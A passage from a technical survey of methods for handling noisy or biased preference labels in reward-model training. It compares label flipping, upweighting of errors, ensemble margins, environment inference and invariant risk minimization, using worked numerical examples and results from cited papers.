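Discarding the error set leaves the cleanest labels, but no pairs in which the shorter response wins. Flipping its labels instead corrects the 80 mistakes but reverses the 180 correct labels. The longer response then wins every pair, so the 200 pairs in which the shorter response was better are all mislabelled, whatever the noise rate. At 30% noise, flipping would cut the number of wrong labels from 300 to 200. Anyone who checked a random sample would call that an improvement, even though the data would no longer contain any minority pairs.

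Upweighting does less harm here than the shares of wrong labels suggest. Suppose the models also have the quality signal from before, which favours the better response in 75% of pairs. After balancing, the final model ranks every pair by that signal at both noise levels, so it is right on 75% of each group. Its quality bonus shrinks from 1.10 without noise to 0.71 at 10% noise and 0.47 at 20%, but it would shrink just as much without upweighting. If we flip or discard the error set instead, the final model always scores the longer response higher and is wrong on every pair in which the shorter one is better. Upweighting may do more harm in a large network, which can memorize individual mistakes as this two-feature model can't, and is more likely to when each mistake is repeated three times.

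The quality signal also spreads out the margins. At 10% noise, the initial model adds 0.94 to the score of the longer response and 0.71 to the score of the response that the signal favours. In 155 of the 260 errors, the signal favours the chosen response, the margin is −0.23, and 20 of the labels are wrong. In the other 105, the signal favours the rejected response, the margin is −1.65, and 60 of the labels are wrong. Mislabelled pairs are therefore concentrated at the lowest margins. Restricting the error set to margins below −1 might isolate the length-driven errors if the labels were clean, but here it would select mostly mislabelled pairs. Flipping those 105 pairs would correct 60 labels but make 45 correct labels wrong.

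### Scoring pairs with an ensemble

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied the lowest margins in real data. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs from HH-RLHF, shuffling the order each time, and defined a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the ten:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_i^{(k)}.$$

The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though every model had trained on them.

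Wang, Zheng and colleagues then sorted the pairs by strength, split them into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each part. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on validation data, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other six parts all produced useful models, though the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, models trained on those parts improved. They took this as confirmation that the labels had been wrong.

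The noise-free version of the 1,000 pairs would give the same pattern. Suppose we train a model on only the 200 pairs where the shorter response is better. It learns that shorter responses win, and scores 20% on validation data with the original mixture. If we flip those 200 labels and train again, it scores 80%, even though all the original labels were right. Any consistent minority of pairs or people will look like a set of mistakes when the validation data come mostly from the majority.

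The labels of the validation set therefore matter a great deal. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used three versions: the original annotations, labels from GPT-4, and the subset on which the two agreed. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The low agreement on the last group is decent evidence that many of its labels were mistakes. However, 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, so this figure doesn't justify flipping a fifth of the data. GPT-4's labels also aren't an independent check if the suspected feature is length, since language models used as judges tend to favour long responses.

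On the original annotations, ordinary training reached higher peak performance than any method that flipped the suspicious labels or softened them (counted the pair as partly a win for each response). Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the original validation labels contain the same kind of noise as the training data. On the other two sets, the methods that corrected labels were more stable and did better overall.

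Their explanation may well be right, but the result would look the same if the corrected models had lost a minority's preferences. Labels from one judge can't represent a population whose members disagree, and the subset on which GPT-4 and the annotators agree leaves out the contested pairs. The GPT-4 labels are more useful for checking a bias such as list formatting, provided GPT-4 doesn't share it.

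HH-RLHF also contains disagreement that isn't noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that its helpfulness and harmlessness halves conflict, so an ensemble trained on both may give a negative margin to a pair whose annotator correctly followed the instructions for one half. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the corrected reward models clearly improved chatbots' harmlessness but did less for their helpfulness, and suggest that the two goals might conflict.

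### Flipped labels as the ground truth

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*RLTHF*, 2025) built on this result when they tested a way to reduce human annotation. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every pair with a negative margin (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts). They used the flipped labels as the ground truth for all their experiments, including those in which "humans" supplied corrections.

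To check the flips, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a language model on each version of the data by direct preference optimization and compared its responses with those of the model before this training. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the flipped ones. On TL;DR, the rates were 59.4% and 60.2%, a difference that sampling error could explain with a test set of 4,000 prompts. They conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong.

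That conclusion can hold even if a minority's preferences are lost, as the 1,000 pairs show at 30% noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons and was prompted to give the ranking that most humans would give. A model that no longer reflected a minority's preferences would score no worse on such a test, and might score better.

### Separating the two without new labels

One option is to keep the upweighting but clean the error set first. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, did this for text classifiers. For each misclassified example, they took the features $h$ from the layer before the network's output and measured their distance $d$ from $\bar{h}$, the average over all examples with the same recorded class:

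$$d^2 = (h-\bar{h})^{\top} C^{-1} (h-\bar{h}).$$

The class's covariance matrix $C$ gives less weight to distance in directions where the class varies a lot. Examples beyond a threshold were removed from the error set and kept their ordinary weight, while the rest were upweighted as usual.

On MultiNLI, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3% and left average accuracy at 83.0%. On FEVER, a task of checking claims against evidence, average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4% and worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 50.5% to 50.2%.

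The method assumes that mislabelled examples lie far from their recorded class and that minority examples lie close to theirs. Chen and colleagues read 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers and 1 of the other examples had annotation errors, compared with 10 and 4 in MultiNLI. So outliers are more likely to be mislabelled, but at least three quarters of those read in each dataset had correct labels. Most FEVER outliers were supported claims, the class that contains the worst group, and this may be why that group didn't benefit. The threshold depended on a setting that Chen and colleagues chose using worst-group accuracy on FEVER's validation data, so the method still needs group labels.

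Another way to find outliers is to compare each label with the labels of similar examples. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches recorded labels to a reward model's predictions and leaves a set fraction unmatched, so that training ignores examples whose labels contradict those of similar responses. This protects a minority only if its pairs are similar to one another and different from everyone else's. If two annotators disagree about the same responses, the less common view contradicts the consensus, so training may ignore it.

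The same paper shows how much estimates of label noise depend on the method. Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions, flagged 39% of the examples in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer. Each example was a single response marked good or bad, rather than a pair. A good response may have been rejected because the other one was better, so many of the flagged labels may not be mistakes. With two possible labels, a rate of 48% is close to what we would expect if the model couldn't predict the labels.

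A model that filters its own training data can also reinforce its own errors. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. With 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped at random, the method scored 74.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training and 67.6% for a single model choosing its own pairs. Flipped labels also became easier to find. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for an ordinary model.

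Peer review helps when the two models make different errors. It works well on randomly flipped labels, because they have no pattern that both models could learn. But both can learn a spurious feature. If both have learned to favour length, they will have high losses on the same 260 pairs, and each model's selection will leave those pairs out of the other's training data.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues also provide some evidence that high-loss pairs in real data are not simply pairs with reversed labels. They trained a reward model only on pairs with high average loss and low accuracy, then used it to train a chatbot. If most of those labels were wrong, the chatbot should have become worse. It lost 30.0% of comparisons on helpfulness and won 20.3%, but on harmlessness it won 34.0% and lost 20.0%.

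### Estimating how likely each label is to be wrong

Instead of sorting pairs into good and bad, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair. If $p_i$ is the probability that an annotator would truly prefer the recorded winner, the probability of the record itself is

$$\tilde{p}_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i).$$

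Training fits $\tilde{p}_i$ rather than $p_i$ to the data. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the responses, how probable their text is under the language model, and the rewards the model gives them. These features don't depend on which response won, so the regression can learn that annotators often mislabel pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, but it can't directly learn that a label is more likely to be wrong when it favours the shorter response.

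The suspicion enters through $p_i$. In direct preference optimization, a pair pulls on the model with a strength of $1-p_i$, and the correction changes this to

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i}\,(1-p_i).$$

For a pair with a margin of −2, the pull is 0.88 without the correction, 0.43 if $\varepsilon_i = 0.1$ and 0.12 if $\varepsilon_i = 0.3$. At $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$ the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 it pushes the model towards the rejected response. Just Train Twice would instead multiply the pair's weight.

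Xu, Ye and colleagues assume that all annotators share one underlying preference and depart from it only because of outside causes, such as distraction or tampering. Under that assumption, a second type of annotator can only appear as a high flip rate. The approach is also circular, because their proof that the estimated flip probabilities converge requires the model's $p_i$ to be correct already.

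Without such assumptions, the choices don't determine the flip rate. In the 1,000 pairs at 10% noise, the longer response wins 74% of the time. This rate fits a true preference of 74% with no flips, a preference of 80% with 10% flips, or a universal preference for longer responses with 26% flips. Only the restrictions on $p_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ can distinguish these explanations, and the third would treat every real preference for the shorter response as a labelling error.

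In tests on the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels flipped, the method stayed 70.8% accurate, while the best alternative fell to 54.1%. But a logistic model of the same kinds of features generated the simulated flips. With no added flips, the method improved accuracy by 2.3 points and did not improve the win rate.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, look for evidence outside the labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and learn weights for the training pairs so that the resulting model keeps its preferences when the prompt's wording changes. A model that has memorized wrong labels may well fail this test, but one that picks the longer response every time always passes because it ignores the prompt.

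### Asking people again

New labels can settle whether a pair is mislabelled when the existing labels can't, and margins can help choose which pairs to relabel. In the procedure that Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested, a language model first labels all the pairs and a reward model trains on those labels. The procedure then ranks the pairs by margin, automatically flips the labels of the very lowest, and sends the next lowest to people. The next round of training includes four copies of each corrected pair, along with high-margin pairs that the reward model seems to have right. Just Train Twice uses the same kind of repetition, but here a person confirms each label before it is repeated.

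New labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. In a version with a weaker initial labeller, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with the full procedure but 75.7% without the human labels. With the human labels but without upweighting by repetition and filtering of doubtful pairs, it was 75.8%, so upweighting helped once the labels were reliable. However, the human labels were simulated, and wherever the reward model had flipped an annotator's label, both they and the test labels used the flipped version. These results therefore don't show what would happen if real people held a minority view.

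Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, note that flip rates for individual examples generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone. They estimate the rates with the help of a small set of clean labels, which could come from an expert audit or repeated annotation. What counts as noise then depends on who does the auditing, as their own example shows. In it, one of two suitable responses to a user offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They treat the practical response as the true preference, so if an annotator who values emotional support chooses the empathetic one, that choice counts as noise.

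Repeated annotation can also override minority views if different annotators supply the new labels, because their majority will outvote a minority view as readily as a mistake. A second answer from the original annotator could help to tell the two apart.

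## Searching for environments in which the learned rule fails

A spurious feature rarely predicts people's choices equally well across environments. Annotators picked the longer response more often in RLCD than in WebGPT, so a length bonus that fits one dataset is wrong for the other. If quality relates to choices the same way in both, comparing the datasets can show which feature to trust, even to a developer who has never thought about length. Invariant learning methods rely on such comparisons. They normally require labels for the environment each example came from, but researchers have also tried to infer these labels.

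### Invariant risk minimization

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that a model extracts from an input $x$ with label $y$. The features are invariant if, for every value $h$ and any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2].$$

Once we know the features, learning the environment doesn't change our prediction of the label. For preference data, a given difference in reward between two responses should therefore imply the same chance that the first is preferred to the second in every environment.

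Features that carry no information can also meet this condition, so invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines it with an ordinary training loss. A reward model is usually a language model with a single linear layer on top that turns its features into a score, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that make the same final layer optimal in every environment. The practical version replaces that layer with a multiplier $w$ fixed at 1, and penalises the model if a different multiplier would lower the loss in some environment:

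$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the Bradley–Terry loss, multiplying every reward by $w$ multiplies every margin $m$ by $w$, so $R^e(w) = -\mathbb{E}_e[\log\sigma(wm)]$. Differentiating at $w=1$ gives the penalty for preference pairs:

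$$P_e = \Big( \mathbb{E}_e\big[\, m\,\sigma(-m) \,\big] \Big)^2 .$$

A pair with a margin of 2 adds 0.24 to the sum inside the brackets, and a pair with a margin of −2 subtracts 1.76. These contributions cancel when the environment holds about 7.4 correctly ranked pairs for each misranked one, which matches the odds implied by a margin of 2. The penalty therefore measures whether the reward model is overconfident or underconfident in each environment.

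The method has had mixed results even when the environments are known. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) notes that it is guaranteed to find an invariant predictor only under restrictive assumptions, such as a linear data-generating process and access to many environments. The paper also cites a careful comparison on image classification in which neither the method nor other invariant learners consistently beat ordinary training.

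### Inferring the environments

Creager and colleagues' own method, known as EIIL, uses the same penalty to look for environments:

1. Train an initial model in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first of two environments, starting from random values. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to make the frozen model's penalty as large as possible.
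3. Draw an environment for each example from its final probability. Train a new model from scratch on the result, using invariant risk minimization or group DRO.

The second step has a simple solution for preference pairs. With $N$ pairs, it maximises

$$\left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i\, m_i\,\sigma(-m_i) \right| + \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-q_i)\, m_i\,\sigma(-m_i) \right| .$$

Each pair contributes a term that is positive if the initial model ranks the pair correctly and negative if it doesn't. Terms of opposite sign cancel if they share an environment, so the total is largest when all the positive terms are in one environment and all the negative terms are in the other. The second environment is then the same error set that error-based upweighting uses. If the initial model has memorized its training pairs, every term is positive and every assignment gives the same total, so the search has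 no basis for choosing between assignments.

In CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation to the search, the inferred environments again corresponded to the initial model's errors and its correct predictions.

The main test used CMNIST, handwritten digits in two colours. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the recorded label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% of the test images. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the table gives worst-group accuracy, and the method with known groups is group DRO.

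| Test accuracy | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.8% | 60.3% | 61.6% |
| EIIL | 68.4% | 78.7% | 67.0% |
| Known environments or groups | 65.5% | 84.6% | 69.8% |

On CMNIST, EIIL beat invariant risk minimization trained on the original environments. Those environments differ only slightly in how often colour matches the label, whereas an inferred split can separate all the matches from the mismatches. On Waterbirds, the search worked better with an initial model that was not fully trained, probably because such a model relies more on the background. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned all the methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they still used group labels for validation.

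They also varied the share of wrong labels in CMNIST. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat invariant risk minimization. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than invariant risk minimization but better than ordinary training, and below 10% it failed. With few wrong labels, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the initial model learns shape and the search produces environments in which shape fails.

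### What the environments would look like for preference pairs

In the earlier example of 1,000 correctly labeled pairs, the better response is longer in 800 pairs, and the quality signal is right in 75% of pairs. The initial model always prefers the longer response. One inferred environment holds the 800 pairs in which the longer response won, and the other holds the 200 in which the shorter one won. Preferring the longer response is always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while the quality signal is right 75% of the time in both. A reward based on quality alone, with a bonus of 1.10, has a penalty of zero in each environment.

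The developer has to choose $\lambda$ here, but not an upweighting factor. The training objective averages the loss within each environment and then adds the averages, so each of the 200 pairs counts four times as much as each of the 800.

A person could also read a sample from the smaller environment and notice that the winning responses are all short. Creager and colleagues suggest using inferred environments to find subgroups on which a model does badly. This may be the safest use of inferred environments for preference data, because a reader who found that the smaller environment consisted of careless annotations could discard the inference.

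If the quality signal is right in 85% of pairs, the initial model follows quality instead. The 850 pairs it predicts correctly form one environment, and the 150 it gets wrong form the other. Quality is always right in the first and always wrong in the second, while the longer response wins 80% of the time in both, so length becomes the invariant feature. Training on these environments would discard the quality signal and keep the length bonus, which does as much harm as upweighting the same errors.

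Wrong labels also make a good feature look unstable. In the version with a 75% quality signal and 10% of the labels wrong, the signal agrees with the recorded choice in 74% of the pairs that a length-driven model gets right but only 60% of those it gets wrong. The best quality bonus is therefore 1.03 in the first environment and 0.39 in the second. The damage is slight in this small example because a model can fit both environments with a quality bonus of about 0.7 and a bonus of about 0.1 for the shorter response, so quality still determines the ranking. The damage could be greater with many features and heavier noise.

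Later methods try to depend less on the initial model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, alternate between training the inference model and the invariant model. The inference model has one output head per environment, and each example goes to the environment whose head best predicts its label. A term in the loss prevents the environments from copying the labels, as would happen if every positive example were put in one environment.

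That safeguard would do little for preference pairs. Suppose we list the two responses in random order and record whether the first one won. The first response won about half the time among both the initial model's errors and its correct predictions, so an environment made up entirely of errors looks balanced. Another term in Huang and colleagues' loss penalizes differences in the current invariant model's performance across environments. This makes the search less likely to treat quality as spurious if that model has begun to learn quality, but it does the same for length if the model has begun to learn length.

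### Two causal stories for the same data

The trouble goes deeper than any particular algorithm. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, constructed an example with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$, each equal to 0 or 1. Both labels are equally common, and the pooled data have these probabilities:

| | $X_2$ matches $Y$ | $X_2$ differs from $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ matches $Y$ | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
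| $X_1$ differs from $Y$ | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

So $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time. Two equally large environments could have produced this table in either of two ways:

| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature, which causes the label | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
| How often it matches the label | 75% in both environments | 85% in both environments |
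| Spurious feature | $X_2$ | $X_1$ |
| How often it matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 80% in one, 70% in the other |

The two rates for $X_2$ average 85% in the first story, and the two rates for $X_1$ average 75% in the second. The matches are independent of each other within each environment, so multiplying the rates gives the same four probabilities in both stories. No amount of data can distinguish the stories without the environment labels, which would let us see which feature's rate changes.

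In a preference dataset, $X_1$ might record which response is more accurate and $X_2$ which is longer. Either annotators reward accuracy and the longer response happens to win more often in one batch than in another, or they reward length and the more accurate response happens to win more often in one batch than in another. A reward model that removes the effect of length is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

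The analogy is imperfect because Lin and colleagues generate the spurious feature from the label, whereas an annotator's choice can't affect the length of a response that already exists. Even so, length will predict choices without being what annotators want if a more capable writer produces responses that are longer and also better in ways the reward model can't detect.

Lin and colleagues' first theorem generalises the example. For any pooled distribution of inputs and labels generated from invariant and spurious features, a different division of the features, which counts at least one of the spurious features as invariant, could have generated exactly the same distribution. Inputs and labels alone therefore never determine which features are spurious. A method that seems to work without environment labels must rely on some further assumption.

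Experiments tested this on CMNIST, which follows the first scenario, and on a new dataset, MCOLOR, which follows the second. In MCOLOR, colour causes the label and the digit's shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Test accuracy | CMNIST: shape is invariant | MCOLOR: colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
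| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the invariant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Colour is the stronger predictor in both training sets, so EIIL looks for environments in which colour fails and ends up relying on shape. This works well on CMNIST, but on MCOLOR its test accuracy is far below chance. Its training accuracy was 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, so a developer could not have detected the failure from the training results. Only the method with known environments did well on both datasets.

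In his later thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) accepts that EIIL still depends on an assumption. Instead of requiring environment labels, it assumes that the initial model is not robust to the shift in question. A developer applying EIIL to a reward model would have to know that the model had mostly learned spurious features in the first round of training, and might well then be able to name those features.

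Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility for graph data, such as molecules. They then propose two assumptions that make side information unnecessary. First, the relation between each spurious feature and the label must vary across the training environments. Second, in every environment, the invariant and spurious features must differ in how strongly they relate to the label. They state that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

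With the numbers above, however, $X_2$ is the stronger feature in every environment under both stories, so the assumption holds in both and can't by itself show which is true. Chen, Bian and colleagues' method also requires an assistant model that is sensitive to changes of environment, and separates the examples this model gets right from those it gets wrong. The choice between the two stories has to depend on that requirement, much as it depends on the initial model in EIIL.

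### Adding an auxiliary variable

*ZIN* bases the environments on an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the date or place of collection, instead of on the inputs and labels. A function $\rho(Z)$ gives each example's share in each of $K$ environments, so two examples with the same $Z$ must get the same shares.

To measure whether a feature is stable, the method trains one shared final layer $\omega$ and a separate final layer $\omega_k$ for each environment. The penalty is the amount by which the separate layers reduce the loss:

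$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi) \Big],$$

where $R$ is the overall loss and $R_k$ is the part of it that falls in environment $k$. The search for $\rho$ makes the penalty as large as possible, while the model tries to find features that keep it small.

Lin and colleagues prove that the method finds the invariant features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. Write $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the lowest average loss that a predictor of $Y$ can reach with the given information, $X_v$ for the invariant features and $X_s^k$ for a single spurious feature. The conditions are:

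$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for every } X_s^k \text{ and some } \rho.$$

The first condition means that $Z$ does not help predict the label once we know the invariant features. The second requires that some split based on $Z$ exposes each spurious feature. Both are also necessary, because the method can exclude an invariant feature if the first fails and keep a spurious one if the second fails.

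EIIL violates the first condition because it assigns each example to an environment separately. It could put every pair that the quality signal predicts correctly in one environment and all the other pairs in the second, which would make quality look unstable. A similar split exists for any feature that isn't a perfect predictor.

In a simulation where the spurious correlation changed over time, the method worked almost as well when given the time of each example as invariant risk minimization did when given the true environments. In the setting with the largest change, worst-case accuracy was 85.4% for the method and 85.5% for invariant risk minimization, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL.

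On real data, performance can depend heavily on the choice of $Z$. In one CelebA task, the model had to recognise smiling faces when gender was a spurious feature. Gender labels were withheld, but other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses, served as $Z$. With one annotation, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while invariant risk minimization with gender labels reached 75.0%.

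In another task, predicting land cover from satellite data, using location gave 66.1% accuracy in an unfamiliar region and using climate gave 62.5%. EIIL, which used neither, reached 64.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the climate result to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps predict what grows in a place.

### Candidates in preference data

A preference dataset may record when it was collected, which project it came from, the topic of each prompt and the model that wrote each response. The label is which response won, so the side information $Z$ has to describe the pair without revealing the winner. Lin and colleagues advise using as much of it as possible, provided it is neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label.

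Splitting the data by collection date can expose a spurious rule, but it can also make a valid one look spurious. Language models change over the months, so the better response may usually be longer in early batches and shorter in later ones, and nobody prefers a response because of the month it was collected. However, organisations also revise their guidelines and hire new annotators. If the guidelines start to favour caution halfway through a project, the same two responses can get different verdicts before and after the change. Splitting by date would then make caution look spurious even though the organisation wanted it.

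Splitting by data source usually gives more variation but also causes more problems. Length predicts choices to different degrees in WebGPT and RLCD, as the second condition requires, but the two projects also differ in their tasks and in how they produced the labels. In HH-RLHF, features that signal harmlessness can predict opposite choices in the helpfulness and harmlessness halves, so an invariant method could discard the features that the annotators had to judge.

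Prompt topic raises a subtler problem because people may want a long answer about the causes of a war and a short one to an arithmetic question. The value of length then varies by topic for a good reason, and a reward model that ignored length would be worse. In principle, the method could keep a feature such as "suitable length for this prompt", which is stable across topics, but only if the model has already learned to represent it.

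The identity of the models that wrote the two responses seems the best of the four. Annotators usually don't know which model wrote which response, so a model's identity can affect their choices only through the text. Models also differ in style, so the better response may tend to be the longer one for some pairs of models and the shorter one for others. The developer should record the two models without indicating which one won, because a field for "writer of the chosen response" would leak the label.

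Even so, the writer's identity can carry information about quality that the reward model misses. If one model makes fewer factual errors and the reward model can't detect them, knowing which model wrote each response improves the prediction, so the first condition fails. A sensible compromise would be to use writer identity only within a single project, where the same annotators followed the same instructions throughout.

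None of the four is reliable if annotators are more careful in some parts of the data than in others. Suppose the quality signal agrees with the choice in 75% of pairs from one batch and 90% from another. The best quality bonus is 1.10 in the first batch and 2.20 in the second, so fitting a separate final layer to each batch lowers the loss, and the quality signal is penalized. The two batches rank responses the same way and differ only in noise, but the penalty counts this difference as instability.

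The opposite failure occurs when a bias never varies. If all annotators choose the longer response too often by the same small amount, length appears invariant under any split. A developer also can't test the first condition directly, because that would require knowing the invariant features. Chen, Bian and colleagues make the same objection to *ZIN*, that its requirements can't be verified without further assumptions.

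### Identifying what annotators share

Annotator identifiers are another form of side information. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) use them in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* to argue that the non-spurious factors in reward modelling are identifiable even without a surrogate for the spurious ones. A surrogate is an observed variable, such as response length, that stands in for a spurious factor.

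Their model turns each prompt and response $T$ into $n$ hidden factors, $Z = h(T)$. (This $Z$ is unrelated to the auxiliary variable in *ZIN*.) Annotator $k$ pays attention to a subset $A_k$ of the factors and gives the response a reward

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k ,$$

where $W^{(k)}$ holds the annotator's weights and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. If one annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues prove that the factors shared by all annotators are identifiable up to an invertible transformation, so a model can recover the information in them without necessarily separating one from another.

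Two more assumptions connect the shared factors to the non-spurious ones. Every annotator must use every non-spurious factor, and no spurious factor may influence every annotator.

This avoids Lin and colleagues' counterexample because it doesn't start from pooled inputs and labels. If one annotator's choices ignore length, then length can't be a shared factor, so the two explanations no longer fit the data equally well. The second assumption guarantees that such an annotator exists. In effect, the proof replaces the missing environment labels with annotator labels and defines a spurious factor as one that at least one annotator ignores.

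The theorem makes several demands that preference data may not meet:

- The annotators' weights must include $n$ linearly independent vectors, so there must be at least as many distinct annotators as there are factors.
- Rewards must be linear in the factors. If the right length depends on the question, then suitability of length has to be a factor already.
- The proof treats each annotator's noisy reward as observed, whereas a preference pair records only which response won.
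- The proof also limits the number of factors that the fitted model may use to the true number, both for each annotator and for the shared set. Nobody knows these numbers for text.

The assumptions about people are even harder to accept. Length, confident wording and neat formatting are worrying because they may sway nearly everyone, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor considered by everyone is indistinguishable from a real one. Annotators also don't all attend to everything that matters. Someone who can't read code won't notice a bug in it, so under the theorem, the code's correctness would fall outside the shared set.

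Adding annotators makes one assumption more likely to hold and the other less likely. If a spurious factor influences each annotator independently with a probability of 95%, the chance that it influences all of 100 annotators is only 0.6%, so the theorem would almost certainly exclude it. But if each annotator has a 1% chance of overlooking a particular real factor, the chance that all 100 use it is 37%. A practical version would probably need to look for factors that most annotators share, which the theorem doesn't cover.

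The definition also affects minorities. If some annotators care about traditional values and others are indifferent to them, the method classes those values with the spurious factors because not everyone shares them. It would remove any preference that distinguishes one annotator type from another, whether the majority or the minority holds it. That may suit a developer who wants a reward model based only on common ground, but not one who wants to represent the groups separately.

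A surrogate was available in all of Ng and colleagues' experiments, so they don't test the claim about unknown spurious factors. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right" to training responses so that agreement with the user usually coincided with the correct answer. As the strength of this link varied in the test data, their method's lowest accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. A second experiment used product reviews in which mentions of colour coincided with positive labels and mentions of size with negative ones. Their method's lowest accuracy there was 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model.

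These are useful gains for known biases, but the surrogate version keeps only factors that are statistically independent of the surrogate. If the surrogate is length, a reward model could also stop rewarding thoroughness, because thorough answers tend to be long.

### Applications to reward models

No published study appears to have inferred environments from preference pairs and trained a reward model on them. The closest work, *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), uses known environments and applies an invariance penalty to the language model itself. It presents the same underlying request in several forms, and the model should behave equally well in all of them. One form might be a multiple-choice question that a simple rule can grade, and another an open-ended prompt that is written to get around the model's safeguards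 and has to be graded by a less reliable judge.

Wang, Yao and colleagues show that an obvious penalty, the variance of the loss across forms, can backfire. With losses $R_1$ and $R_2$ in two forms, its gradient is proportional to

$$(R_1 - R_2)\,(\nabla R_1 - \nabla R_2).$$

Training can therefore close the gap by improving the worse form or by damaging the better one. To prevent the damage, they anchor training to the forms that a rule can grade. The penalty pulls the loss on open-ended prompts towards the loss on these forms, which it treats as a constant and so can't make worse. They report that this raised accuracy across groups of related prompts by 12.71% and consistency on unfamiliar data by 33.49%.

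A reward model trained on inferred environments could fail in a similar way. If it gave every response the same score, its loss would be 0.69 in every environment and its invariance penalty would be zero, so a large $\lambda$ might push it towards scores that hardly differ. An anchor set of comparisons with reliable labels would help, but EIIL doesn't supply one, because it isn't known whether the labels are reliable in either the comparisons the initial model gets wrong or those it gets right. A developer could build one from comparisons that several careful annotators had checked, including some in which the shorter or plainer response was better.

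## Fitting several reward models to hidden types of annotator

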